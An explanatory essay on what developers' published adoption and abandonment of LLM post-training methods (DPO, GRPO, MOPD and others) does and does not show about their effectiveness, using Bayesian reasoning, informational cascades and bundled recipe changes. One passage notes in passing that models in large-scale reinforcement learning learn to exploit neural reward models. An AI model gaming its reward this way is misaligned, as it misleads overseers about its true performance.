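# What developers' reports of adopting and abandoning training methods show about effectiveness

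## What do developers publish about how they train their models?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text and code. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions or answer questions. Post-training is all the training after this stage, which developers use to make a model useful, safe or better at reasoning. A model's recipe is the full sequence of post-training stages, data and settings used to produce it.

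Developers publish parts of their training recipes, and how much they publish varies. In an adoption report, a developer states publicly that it used a method in a released or production model. In an abandonment report, it states publicly that it tried or used a method and dropped it. Readers often take both as evidence of what works, so it matters how much detail the reports give. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe data and recipes as the most important and least transparent parts of post-training. Tülu 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its data and code along with its models.

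### The basic methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good example answers to prompts by raising the probability of every token in those answers. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a checker or scoring model selects the best, and the model is trained on those. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), shows that the two methods are closely related. SFT gives every example a weight of 1, while the survey's version of rejection sampling gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect answers a weight of 0.

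In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates an answer, receives a numerical reward for it, and becomes more likely to produce answers that scored well. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and programming, a simple program can instead check the final answer or run tests on the code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

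Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an RL algorithm that trains the main model alongside a value model, which predicts how much reward to expect. PPO makes an answer more likely according to how far its reward exceeds that prediction, and it limits the size of each change. Wang and colleagues count four models that RLHF with PPO keeps in memory at once: the one being trained, a frozen reference copy of it, the reward model and the value model.

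Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

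Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. The training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse, without using reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the end result. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores a tree of possible continuations of a solution and spends more computation on the promising branches. Developers can run the search when the model answers a question or use it to produce training examples.

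Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) is newer. The developer first trains several specialist models, each on one domain such as coding or mathematics. A single student model then writes its own answers, and at every token the relevant specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states the quantity to minimise as

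L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another and wᵢ is the weight the developer gives to specialist i.

### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Timbers's timeline in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) shows that methods enter and leave published recipes quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) had three steps: SFT on human demonstrations, training a reward model, and PPO. Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) used six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, with no online RL; its reward model only filtered answers. Tülu 3 followed in November 2024 with SFT, DPO and RLVR. Two months later, DeepSeek-R1 relied mainly on large-scale RL with GRPO, with a little SFT beforehand and another round of SFT between two RL stages. By December 2025, DeepSeek was training six specialists, combining them through SFT,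 and finishing with one GRPO run on all domains mixed together. Xiaomi introduced MOPD with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. In April, DeepSeek-V4 used MOPD in place of the mixed run, about four months after that run entered DeepSeek's published recipe. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model in the same way. Not every developer has switched to this method. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) combines three specialists through SFT and ends with more RL.

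### Where the claims appear

A research paper usually covers one method. It gives the training objective, the settings and normally some comparison, though often on models much smaller than those companies release. A technical report accompanies a model release and has to cover everything from data collection to final scores, so any one method may get only a paragraph. The level of detail varies widely. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL alone, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the learning rate, the number of answers per question (16) and the number of training steps (10,400). Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, said in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that Chinese developers are much more willing than others to share fine technical detail. He described NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra as mostly a list of ways to make specialist teachers.

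Lambert and colleagues published more than most developers, including intermediate checkpoints, training data, code and a discussion of methods that did not reliably improve results. They found that, on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had publicly available post-training data. An abstract can contain very little information about how a model was trained. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes a very large open model, mentions only one post-training method, reinforcement learning across several domains and levels of reasoning effort.

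System cards and model cards mainly describe what the finished model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and where it fails. They tend to describe training briefly, naming broad families of methods, such as RLHF, without giving settings. Sometimes the card is the only document available. Lambert and Timbers relied on the model card for DeepSeek V3.1 because that version had no full report.

Company blog posts announce a product or a finding and typically name one or two methods the company wants to highlight. Developers publish incident reports after a model or system has misbehaved. These reports are narrow, but to explain a fault, a developer may have to describe a training change it would otherwise have kept private.

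In interviews, people give opinions and reasons that rarely get into papers. Lambert said in the Interconnects conversation that papers never explain how a developer's organisation chart shapes its recipe, although he thinks the influence is strong. Interviews are less precise than papers, because speakers work partly from memory and, as they acknowledge, some of what they say about other companies is guesswork.

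### Four states of a method

To an outside reader, a method stands in one of four states in relation to a particular developer.

Developers report using some methods, such as GRPO at DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* names it as the algorithm used to train both R1-Zero and R1, and *DeepSeek-V4* names it again for training specialist models.

Some reports describe methods that developers dropped or tried without success. *DeepSeek-V4* says that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage of the previous recipe, and that the developers also stopped using conventional reward models that output a single score. DeepSeek also reported that its attempts to use process reward models and tree search in the R1 project failed.

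A method that developers used earlier can disappear from their later reports without any announcement. DPO had its own stage in both Llama 3 and Tülu 3, but it appears in none of the five 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert recalled that NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron models had used DPO, but he could only guess that the large one had not.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lambert and Timbers summarise its training as text-only SFT followed by RL on text and images together, and they found no mention of MOPD.

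Whether a method counts as adopted or abandoned can depend on the stage, task or model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports dropping the mixed reinforcement learning (RL) stage but still training every specialist with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* rules out neural reward models for reasoning tasks because models in large-scale RL learn to exploit them, but it describes training two such reward models, for helpfulness and safety, to use on general queries. Of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), three had SFT after RL, two went straight to SFT without an RL stage, and the smallest had no SFT.

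Inconsistent naming also makes it hard to tell which models use a method. In their survey, Lambert and Timbers describe the training of GLM-5, another 2026 model, as a series of RL stages with "cross-stage distillation" at the end. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the models that apply ideas related to MOPD. Whether GLM-5 counts as an adoption of MOPD depends on how broadly the term is defined.

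### Three meanings of "works"

A developer who writes that a method works may mean that it is better than doing nothing, better than the alternative, or better than the alternative with the same resources. Testing each claim requires a different experiment.

To show that a method beats doing nothing, a developer tests the model before and after using it. Lambert and colleagues did this for their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Its average score, excluding safety tests, was 76.3 after SFT, 79.0 after DPO and 80.0 after RLVR. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, its score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. These figures are good evidence that the model was better overall after DPO than after SFT alone. They don't show whether PPO, starting from the same SFT model, would have scored higher than 79.0.

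That requires a matched comparison, in which two training runs start from the same model and use the same data and compute, but each uses a different, properly tuned method. A cheaper test is an ablation, which removes or swaps one part of a recipe and keeps the rest fixed. Removing a part only compares it with doing nothing, so developers have to swap in a rival to begin to compare it with alternatives.

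Effectiveness, without further qualification, means a better result than a named alternative with the same amount of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO takes a model to a score of 80 using 1,000 hours of computing, and GRPO takes the same model to 79 using 600. If GRPO would have reached 81 with the remaining 400 hours, it is the more effective method, despite its lower score in the original comparison. A difference in computing like this is plausible, since *DeepSeek-R1* states that GRPO was originally meant to simplify PPO and reduce the resources it needs. The comparison is harder for MOPD, because a fair total would have to include the computing used to train all the specialists.

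Most reports show only whether a method works better than doing nothing. Developers test their checkpoints during training anyway, so before-and-after scores take almost no extra work, whereas a tuned run of the rival method on a large model is expensive and produces a model that nobody will release. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a very large effect, but only as a before-and-after comparison. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL.

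The main table in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on twelve benchmarks for the student before MOPD distillation, the student after it, and the best available teacher. The student improved on ten of the twelve and ended above the teacher on eight. But the teachers are part of MOPD, and the table doesn't compare it with another way of producing one general model, such as putting the student through a single mixed RL run. *DeepSeek-V4* asserts that distillation practically avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed RL, but the passage announcing the switch to distillation gives no score for a version of V4 finished with mixed RL.

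## How much does a report of adoption tell us about whether a method works?

The best reason to treat adoption as evidence is that a developer may have compared two methods without publishing the results, and its choice would then reflect them. Developers also have an incentive to choose well, because a poor method wastes expensive computing and can leave a company with a worse model than its competitors have.

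Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI companies divided their spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 9.6% of it on the training runs that produced its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The companies spent the rest on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data, so outsiders see few of the results. These estimates are rough, and because they cover every kind of research, they don't show how often a company tests one post-training method against another.

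Developers can also test methods at a scale that most outsiders can't afford. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to compare design choices in reinforcement learning. They describe the field's dependence on large experiments as something that "sidelines most of the academic community". The scale matters because a method can lead early in training and lose later. Khatri and colleagues model a training run with the curve

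R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the share of test problems the model solves after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods both start at 0.20 with B = 1. The quick one has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway from its starting score to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The quick method leads by 0.35 to 0.30 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the slow one leads by 0.54 to 0.48 after 16,000. A university group that could only pay for the first 1,000 hours would choose the wrong method. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it likewise improved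 more slowly at first but reached a better final result. They also found that the early part of a stable run predicts the rest quite well, which narrows the developers' advantage, although they usually had to leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get a reliable fit.

### The likelihood ratio

For these reasons, a developer will probably adopt a better method when it finds one. But a reader also needs to know how often the developer adopts methods that are no better. If it adopts those just as often, adoption is no evidence that a method is better, however much money the developer spent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the general principle that evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

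Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(adopted | better) / P(adopted | not better).

P(adopted | better) is the probability that the developer adopts a method, given that the method is better than the one it would replace. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. For a medical test, this is the share of sick people the test flags divided by the share of healthy people it flags.

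Suppose 20 of 100 candidate methods are better than the incumbent, the method the developer uses now. If the developer adopts 80% of the better methods and 20% of the rest, that makes 16 of each, so an adopted method has a 50% chance of being better. Equivalently, adoption has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, which raises the odds that a method is better from 1:4 to 1:1.

If the developer also adopts methods for convenience, and so takes up 50% of those that are no better, it adopts 40 of these along with the same 16 good ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 80/50 = 1.6, and the probability that an adopted method is better falls to 16/56, or about 29%. That probability was 20% before the report, so the reader has learned very little.

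All of these numbers are illustrative, but varying them shows which rate matters more:

| Better methods adopted | Other methods adopted | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an adopted method is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 56% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |

Suppose 20% of new methods beat the incumbent, and a developer adopts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. A method it adopts then has a 50% chance of being better than the incumbent. If the developer adopted every better method, that chance would rise only to 56%. If it instead cut its adoption of the rest to 5%, the chance would rise to 80%. A large budget and private experiments therefore make a developer's adoption of a method good evidence only if the developer uses them to reject methods that don't beat the incumbent.

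The starting odds matter too. If 50 of the 100 candidates were better, the same likelihood ratio of 4 would give a probability of 80% instead of 50%. So a report of adoption is more convincing for a method that has already done well in a matched comparison than for one that nobody has tested against an alternative.

### When several developers adopt the same method

Suppose a second developer runs its own tests on the 32 methods that the first one adopted. Like the first, it adopts 80% of the better methods and 20% of the others, so it keeps about 13 of the 16 better methods and about 3 of the other 16. A method that both developers adopt therefore has an 80% chance of being better, up from 50% based on the first developer's adoption alone.

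If a second developer copied every decision of the first, it would adopt all 32 methods, and the probability that a method is better would stay at 50%. Most copying is partial, but that also weakens the evidence. If the second developer copied nine times out of ten and otherwise ran its own test, it would adopt 98% of the better methods and 92% of the others. The likelihood ratio would be 1.07, and the probability would rise only to 52%.

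Developers can also make the same mistake without copying each other if their tests have the same weakness. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied widely used reinforcement learning techniques and found that most were sensitive to the type of model, the training data and the settings. Two developers that start from the same open model and test on the same mathematics problems may both see a gain that would disappear with a different model or different problems.

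Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers copy one another. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the leaders can learn what works from them, skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as they expected, but Z.ai's is about the same, and they consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion from.

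A clearer example comes from research. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe set separate limits on how much one training step could raise or lower a token's probability, a feature of DAPO, which is a variant of GRPO. They included the feature partly "because of its widespread adoption", so treating their recipe as further evidence for it would count earlier adoptions twice. They later tested DAPO's training objective against two others and replaced it.

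### Informational cascades

Copying can be reasonable for each developer and still leave the field with a worse method. Two economic theory papers from 1992 showed how this happens.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

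Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give a more general model. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to follow earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests. The model can be applied to developers who decide one after another whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be better or worse than the current one. Each developer runs a private test that is right 75% of the time. Developers can see what earlier developers chose, but not their test results.

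1. The first developer follows its own test. Suppose the test favours the method and the developer adopts it.
2. The second developer can work out the first one's test result from its choice. If its own test is also favourable, it adopts. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If both have adopted, the third developer adopts too, even if its own test is unfavourable. The two earlier adoptions make the method better with a probability of 81%. One bad test lowers that to 58%, which still favours adoption.
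4. The fourth developer knows that the third would have adopted in any case, so the third adoption tells it nothing. It faces the same choice as the third developer and also adopts, as do all those after it.

If the first two developers make opposite choices, the process starts over with the third. Two early rejections also start a cascade, and later developers then reject the method even when their own tests favour it.

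In this model, ten adopters are no better evidence than two. If all ten had followed their own tests, each adoption would have had a likelihood ratio of 3, and together they would have raised the odds that the method is better to 59,049 to 1. In a cascade, the probability stays at 81%, so the field settles on the worse method about one time in five. The figure depends on what a developer does in a tie. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the developer follows its own test, which raises the probability to 90%, but that figure doesn't grow with the number of adopters either.

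A single developer can start a cascade. If the developer with the most accurate test chooses first, the second immediately defers to that choice, and everyone's adoption depends on one test. Something similar could happen in post-training if a well-funded developer published first and smaller ones followed.

Cascades also break easily, because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public result can end a long cascade, even if that result is slightly less reliable than a single developer's private test. They also calculated that, over a sequence of 1,000 choices, the probability of ending up in the correct cascade rises from 81% with no public results to 86% with an average of one and 98% with an average of ten. So a published matched comparison can tell us more about whether a method works than a long list of adopters.

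Real developers differ from those in the model. They publish some of their test results, can see how well other companies' models perform, and can try a method on part of a recipe before committing to it. A large private test may also be far more accurate than 75%. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes conditions in which such differences prevent wrong cascades, for example when private tests can be almost perfectly accurate. It also describes an opposing effect, in which people who can watch others' choices have less reason to gather information of their own. The theory shows that widespread adoption can rest on one or two tests. Finding out whether GRPO or any other method spread this way would require knowing what each developer tested before adopting it.

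### The bundle problem

Developers rarely change one thing at a time. A new recipe may combine a new algorithm, new data and several smaller adjustments, and the released model's score reflects all of them. A strong model is evidence that the whole recipe worked, but it doesn't show that each part helped.

Suppose a developer adds two components to its recipe, a new way of filtering training questions and a new penalty for long answers. These are the scores it would get from each combination, again with invented numbers:

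| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70 | 68 |
| With filter | 76 | 74 |

Suppose a developer adds two components to its training recipe, one of them a penalty, and tests only the old recipe and the complete new one. The score rises from 70 to 74, so the developer adopts both components and reports them. Other developers read the report and copy both. But the score would have been 76 without the penalty.

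The developer's adoption of the new recipe is no evidence of whether the penalty helped or hurt. If the penalty had raised the score by two points instead of lowering it by two, the recipe would have scored 78, and the developer would still have adopted it. Adoption was certain in both cases, so the likelihood ratio for the penalty is 1.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards may be a real example. The division doubles every advantage when a model gets 8 of 16 answers right, but multiplies every advantage by about four when it gets 15 right, because the standard deviation is then only 0.24. Questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly therefore get extra weight. Liu and colleagues trained models with and without the division, and found that training on easy questions, where most rewards in a group are the same, was more stable and effective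 without it. DeepSeek trained R1 successfully with GRPO, but that doesn't show the division helped.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't always hurt. Khatri and colleagues compared it with dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation and with not dividing at all, and all three performed similarly on their mathematics problems. The effect seems to depend on the data, so the result of even a careful test by one developer may not apply to another's recipe.

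A component's effect can also depend on the other components. Khatri and colleagues tested using more precise, 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer, which reduces small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. In their early recipe, this change raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a large gain given that repeated runs differed by about 0.02. Removing it from ScaleRL, their finished recipe, made little difference for a model of the same size, but ScaleRL did better with it on a larger model. A developer could truthfully report that the change helped a lot or that it hardly mattered, depending on the recipe and model size it tested.

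Ablations that remove one part at a time also have this weakness. If two components fix the same fault, removing either one changes little, because the other still fixes it. Both then look unnecessary, although removing them together would do serious damage.

To separate all the effects, a developer would have to test every combination. ScaleRL combines eight design choices, which gives 256 combinations if each is either on or off. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each ablation run. At that length, testing every combination would take about 4.1 million GPU-hours, roughly ten times the compute used in their whole study. Removing one choice at a time takes only nine runs, including one of the complete recipe, but that still adds up to 144,000 GPU-hours, more than the 100,000 they used for their largest single run.

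## What other than effectiveness leads a developer to take up or drop a method?

Developers don't have the resources to test every part of a training recipe, so they choose many parts for reasons other than tested effectiveness. In papers and interviews they mention the cost of computing, ease of tuning, the software they already have and how their teams are organised. Fashion and attachment to a company's own inventions may matter too, but they are harder to document.

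### The cost of computing

RL takes a lot of compute, largely because the model has to generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares the compute and memory that PPO, GRPO and DPO require. PPO requires the most. GRPO doesn't need a value model, but generating answers takes just as long. DPO generates no answers during training, so its requirements are close to those of SFT, but the model can't try out behaviour that isn't in the fixed set of pairs it trains on.

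Lower compute was one of two reasons Meta gave for using DPO in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's researchers also tried PPO. In their experience DPO needed less computing on large models and gave better results, most clearly on tests of how well a model follows instructions, such as IFEval. The passage includes no scores or compute figures for either method, and no account of how carefully Meta tuned PPO. A developer's report of a private comparison is stronger evidence of effectiveness than adoption alone, but readers can't tell from this one how large the difference was or whether better settings for PPO would have removed it.

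Avoiding the work of tuning PPO is a good reason to choose DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which came out three months before Llama 3, reports that PPO can outperform DPO once researchers get the details of PPO training right. A developer that chooses DPO avoids much of that work, but may never find out how well PPO could have done.

### The rise and decline of DPO

DPO was already popular by early 2024, and Llama 3 and Tülu 3 both included a DPO stage that year. Meta kept DPO for Llama 4, announced in April 2025, but reduced its role. The new recipe was light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO. Meta said that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so it explores less during RL and becomes worse at reasoning, coding and mathematics.

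Finbarr Timbers, who worked on the Olmo 3 models at the Allen Institute for AI, said in the June 2026 Interconnects conversation that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1. He said most developers now handle preferences through the reward in the RL stage. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, still used SFT, DPO and RL in the same order as Tülu 3.

Lambert hypothesizes that more refined recipes need DPO less. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from other developers' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. Those models write quite differently from the base model that was trained to imitate them, and Lambert thinks this leaves small flaws that DPO can correct. A company that generates its SFT data with its own RL-trained models starts with a smaller mismatch, so DPO has less to correct. On this account, DPO works as well as it ever did, but the rest of the recipe has changed. Lambert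 still expects it to help people building a recipe from scratch with limited compute.

A change in costs could have had the same result. A company that has built systems for large-scale RL on mathematics and code can also use them for preference training, so it saves less by avoiding RL.

Adding a DPO stage to a modern recipe, just before RL, would help distinguish these explanations. If Lambert is right, the final score should barely change. If Meta's finding about exploration applies, the score should fall. If the score rises by more than it would from using the same compute elsewhere, developers dropped DPO too early. DPO's absence from recent recipes is consistent with all three outcomes, so it is weak evidence that the method is ineffective.

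Developers may also be using more preference data than they report. Olmo 3's developers built their DPO pairs without human judges, by taking answers from larger and smaller models of the same family and treating the larger model's answer as the better one. Timbers thought this signal could be quite robust, and that it gets little attention because the largest companies don't need it. Lambert replied, "Or they don't tell us," suggesting that those companies may use it without reporting it.

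### Simplicity and existing software

A recipe with fewer parts is easier to tune and repair. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* lists "simplicity is sustainable" among three design principles, alongside a commitment to test every decision. Timbers called its recipe conservative and thought that was a good choice for a new team. He had seen several recipes become too complex and fail because developers changed too much at once. If a team avoids a complicated method to reduce that risk, its choice doesn't show that the method is worse.

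Microsoft AI is also unusually open about choosing convenience over performance. Its researchers saw some improvement with tokenizers they had trained themselves (a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it), but they used a public one from OpenAI "to simplify integration with existing in-house tools and workflows". This decision was about the base model, not post-training. But without that explanation, readers could easily have assumed that the tokenizer was the best one Microsoft had tried.

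Hardware influences choices in a similar way. Large models often contain layers made up of many small sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. Microsoft compared two designs. One alternated these layers with ordinary ones, while the other used them throughout and added one expert that processes every token. To reach the same result, the alternating design needed about 3% more arithmetic but 18% less training time, and Microsoft chose it. On other hardware, the other design might have been faster. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

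Sometimes developers accept harder training because the finished model will be cheaper or simpler to run. DeepSeek V3.1 combined long reasoning and direct answering as two modes of one model. Lambert said in the Interconnects conversation that everyone who tries this describes it as "hell" to train, but that developers need it for serving users. The method's adoption is therefore poor evidence that combining the two modes makes a model more capable.

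### How MOPD works and who uses it

MOPD, in which one student model learns from several specialists, spread quickly in 2026, and developers have given both technical and organisational reasons for using it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe Xiaomi's procedure:

1. The developer trains one SFT model and copies it to make the student and every specialist. Each specialist then goes through RL with whatever rewards and settings suit its domain.
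2. The student answers a question, and the specialist for that domain, now acting as its teacher, calculates how probable it would have found each token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher found it more probable than the student did, and less likely if the teacher found it less probable. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat with new questions.

In the simplest version, the training signal for each token is

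A = log p(teacher) − log p(student),

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the student gave to the token the student wrote. If the student gave it a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.8, the signal is about +0.69. If the teacher gave it only 0.2, the signal is −0.69. Ordinary RL with an answer checker gives one reward for the whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, so the student gets far more detailed feedback from MOPD.

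The method also works with software that developers already have. Ma and colleagues point out that a team can run this version in its existing PPO or GRPO system by changing only how it calculates the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages each token. They ran the teachers as separate services that scored finished answers while the student was generating others, which added almost no waiting time.

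In June, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 in using MOPD. It had more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation, while *Kimi K3* had nine teachers. Smaller developers also took up the method, for example in *Motif 3* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026). But the developers don't all train the student in the same way.

| Model | Specialists | What the teacher supplies for each token |
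|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | About 6 | Its probability for the token the student wrote, by default combined with a reward for the whole answer |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 10 | Its probabilities for every possible token |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 12 | Its probabilities for every possible token |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | Its probability for the token the student wrote |
| *Micius-Flash* | 4 | Its probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens, with all others added together |

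The computing resources each version needs explain part of this variety. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the single-token version saves resources but is noisy and often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore built the software needed to use every probability. Motif 3's developers had software that could do the same but didn't use it. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, the single-token version did slightly better than one that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The five adoptions of MOPD therefore don't all support the same procedure.

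Other developers also train specialists but combine them differently. StepFun, a Chinese company, trained Step 3.5 Flash with SFT on the specialists' answers, the method also used for MAI-Thinking-1. *K2-Horizon* reports that its largest model was made by merging the weights of experts in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, then correcting the result with more SFT. Weight merging combines the numbers inside several models without further training. Moonshot AI did not mention MOPD for Kimi K2.5 in January but used it for Kimi K3. Lambert expects Microsoft to train narrower specialists next and find out whether it also needs to switch to MOPD.

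### Why MOPD spread

The technical argument for MOPD is that domains interfere with one another when a model learns them in a single RL run. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* calls this a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. With MOPD, each specialist learns one domain without interference, and the student then learns from all of them.

Ma and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the SFT model's performance and 1 is the performance of the specialist in each domain. MOPD averaged 0.937, and a single mixed RL run averaged 0.882. Training on the domains one after another gave 0.775, and the model got worse at mathematics while it was learning software engineering. Interference did occur in this experiment, but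 it was mild in the mixed run, which beat MOPD on two of the five benchmarks.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues at Apple and Duke University found less reason to avoid mixed RL in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026). They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of three domains. Mixed RL achieved 92% to 104% of the specialists' gains, MOPD achieved 96% to 99%, and mixed RL did better in five of the eight cases. These models are small, and interference may grow when a developer combines more than ten domains, as DeepSeek does. But conflict between three domains doesn't seem to be a strong enough reason to give up mixed RL.

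Compute gives no simple answer either, because whether MOPD saves any depends on the alternative. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student in MOPD's final stage reached its teacher's level at instruction following after about 25,000 examples, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But the specialists had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 answers each, so most of the training came before the final stage. That stage also takes more compute than SFT on the specialists' answers. Xie and colleagues used 383 GPU-hours for MOPD on one set of domains and 26 for SFT, with similar accuracy, although these totals leave out the compute needed to generate the specialists' answers for SFT.

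The organisational argument for training separate specialists is that teams can work independently. When one RL run covers everything, a change to the mathematics rewards can mean restarting training for every other domain. Ma and colleagues say that separate specialists let each team choose its own algorithm and data, work in parallel, and restart after a failure without interrupting anyone else. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this advantage even though mixed RL did well in their tests. Lambert and Timbers list it among the reasons for MOPD's rise, along with conflicts between domains and better knowledge of distillation.

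Lambert's account of Olmo 3 shows the same influence in a smaller organisation. He said in the Interconnects conversation that building a reasoning model had pushed against the limits of what the Allen Institute could organise. Its team structure and recipe had barely changed since Tülu 3. The developers fitted reasoning into their existing stages, which was easier than rebuilding the recipe around RL as DeepSeek had done. Lambert thinks their approach has less potential than DeepSeek's, though he doubts that DeepSeek's would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3.

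How a developer organises its teams explains its use of specialists better than its use of MOPD. Teams can also work in parallel if the developer later combines their models through SFT or weight merging, as Microsoft and the developers of K2-Horizon did. DeepSeek already trained specialists before it adopted MOPD. The switch removed the mixed RL run, the last stage that all the domains had to share, but SFT alone could have removed it too. DeepSeek's choice of distillation over SFT therefore needs a technical explanation, but the reason DeepSeek gives, that distillation avoids the losses of mixed RL and weight merging, doesn't address SFT.

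The teams also can't be fully independent. Lambert read out a passage from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra report, which says that distillation worked poorly when the teachers had gone through substantially different training. NVIDIA had this problem because it developed the teachers and the student in parallel. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the student can fail to recover some skills when the teachers' later training differed, even if they all came from the same starting model.

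Ma and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model from outside. The student scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, down from 54.5% before distillation. With the original specialist it had reached 65.3%. Specialists may therefore become harder to combine when teams develop them more freely, and a developer that adopts MOPD for organisational reasons may have to give up some of the freedom it wanted.

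### Fashion

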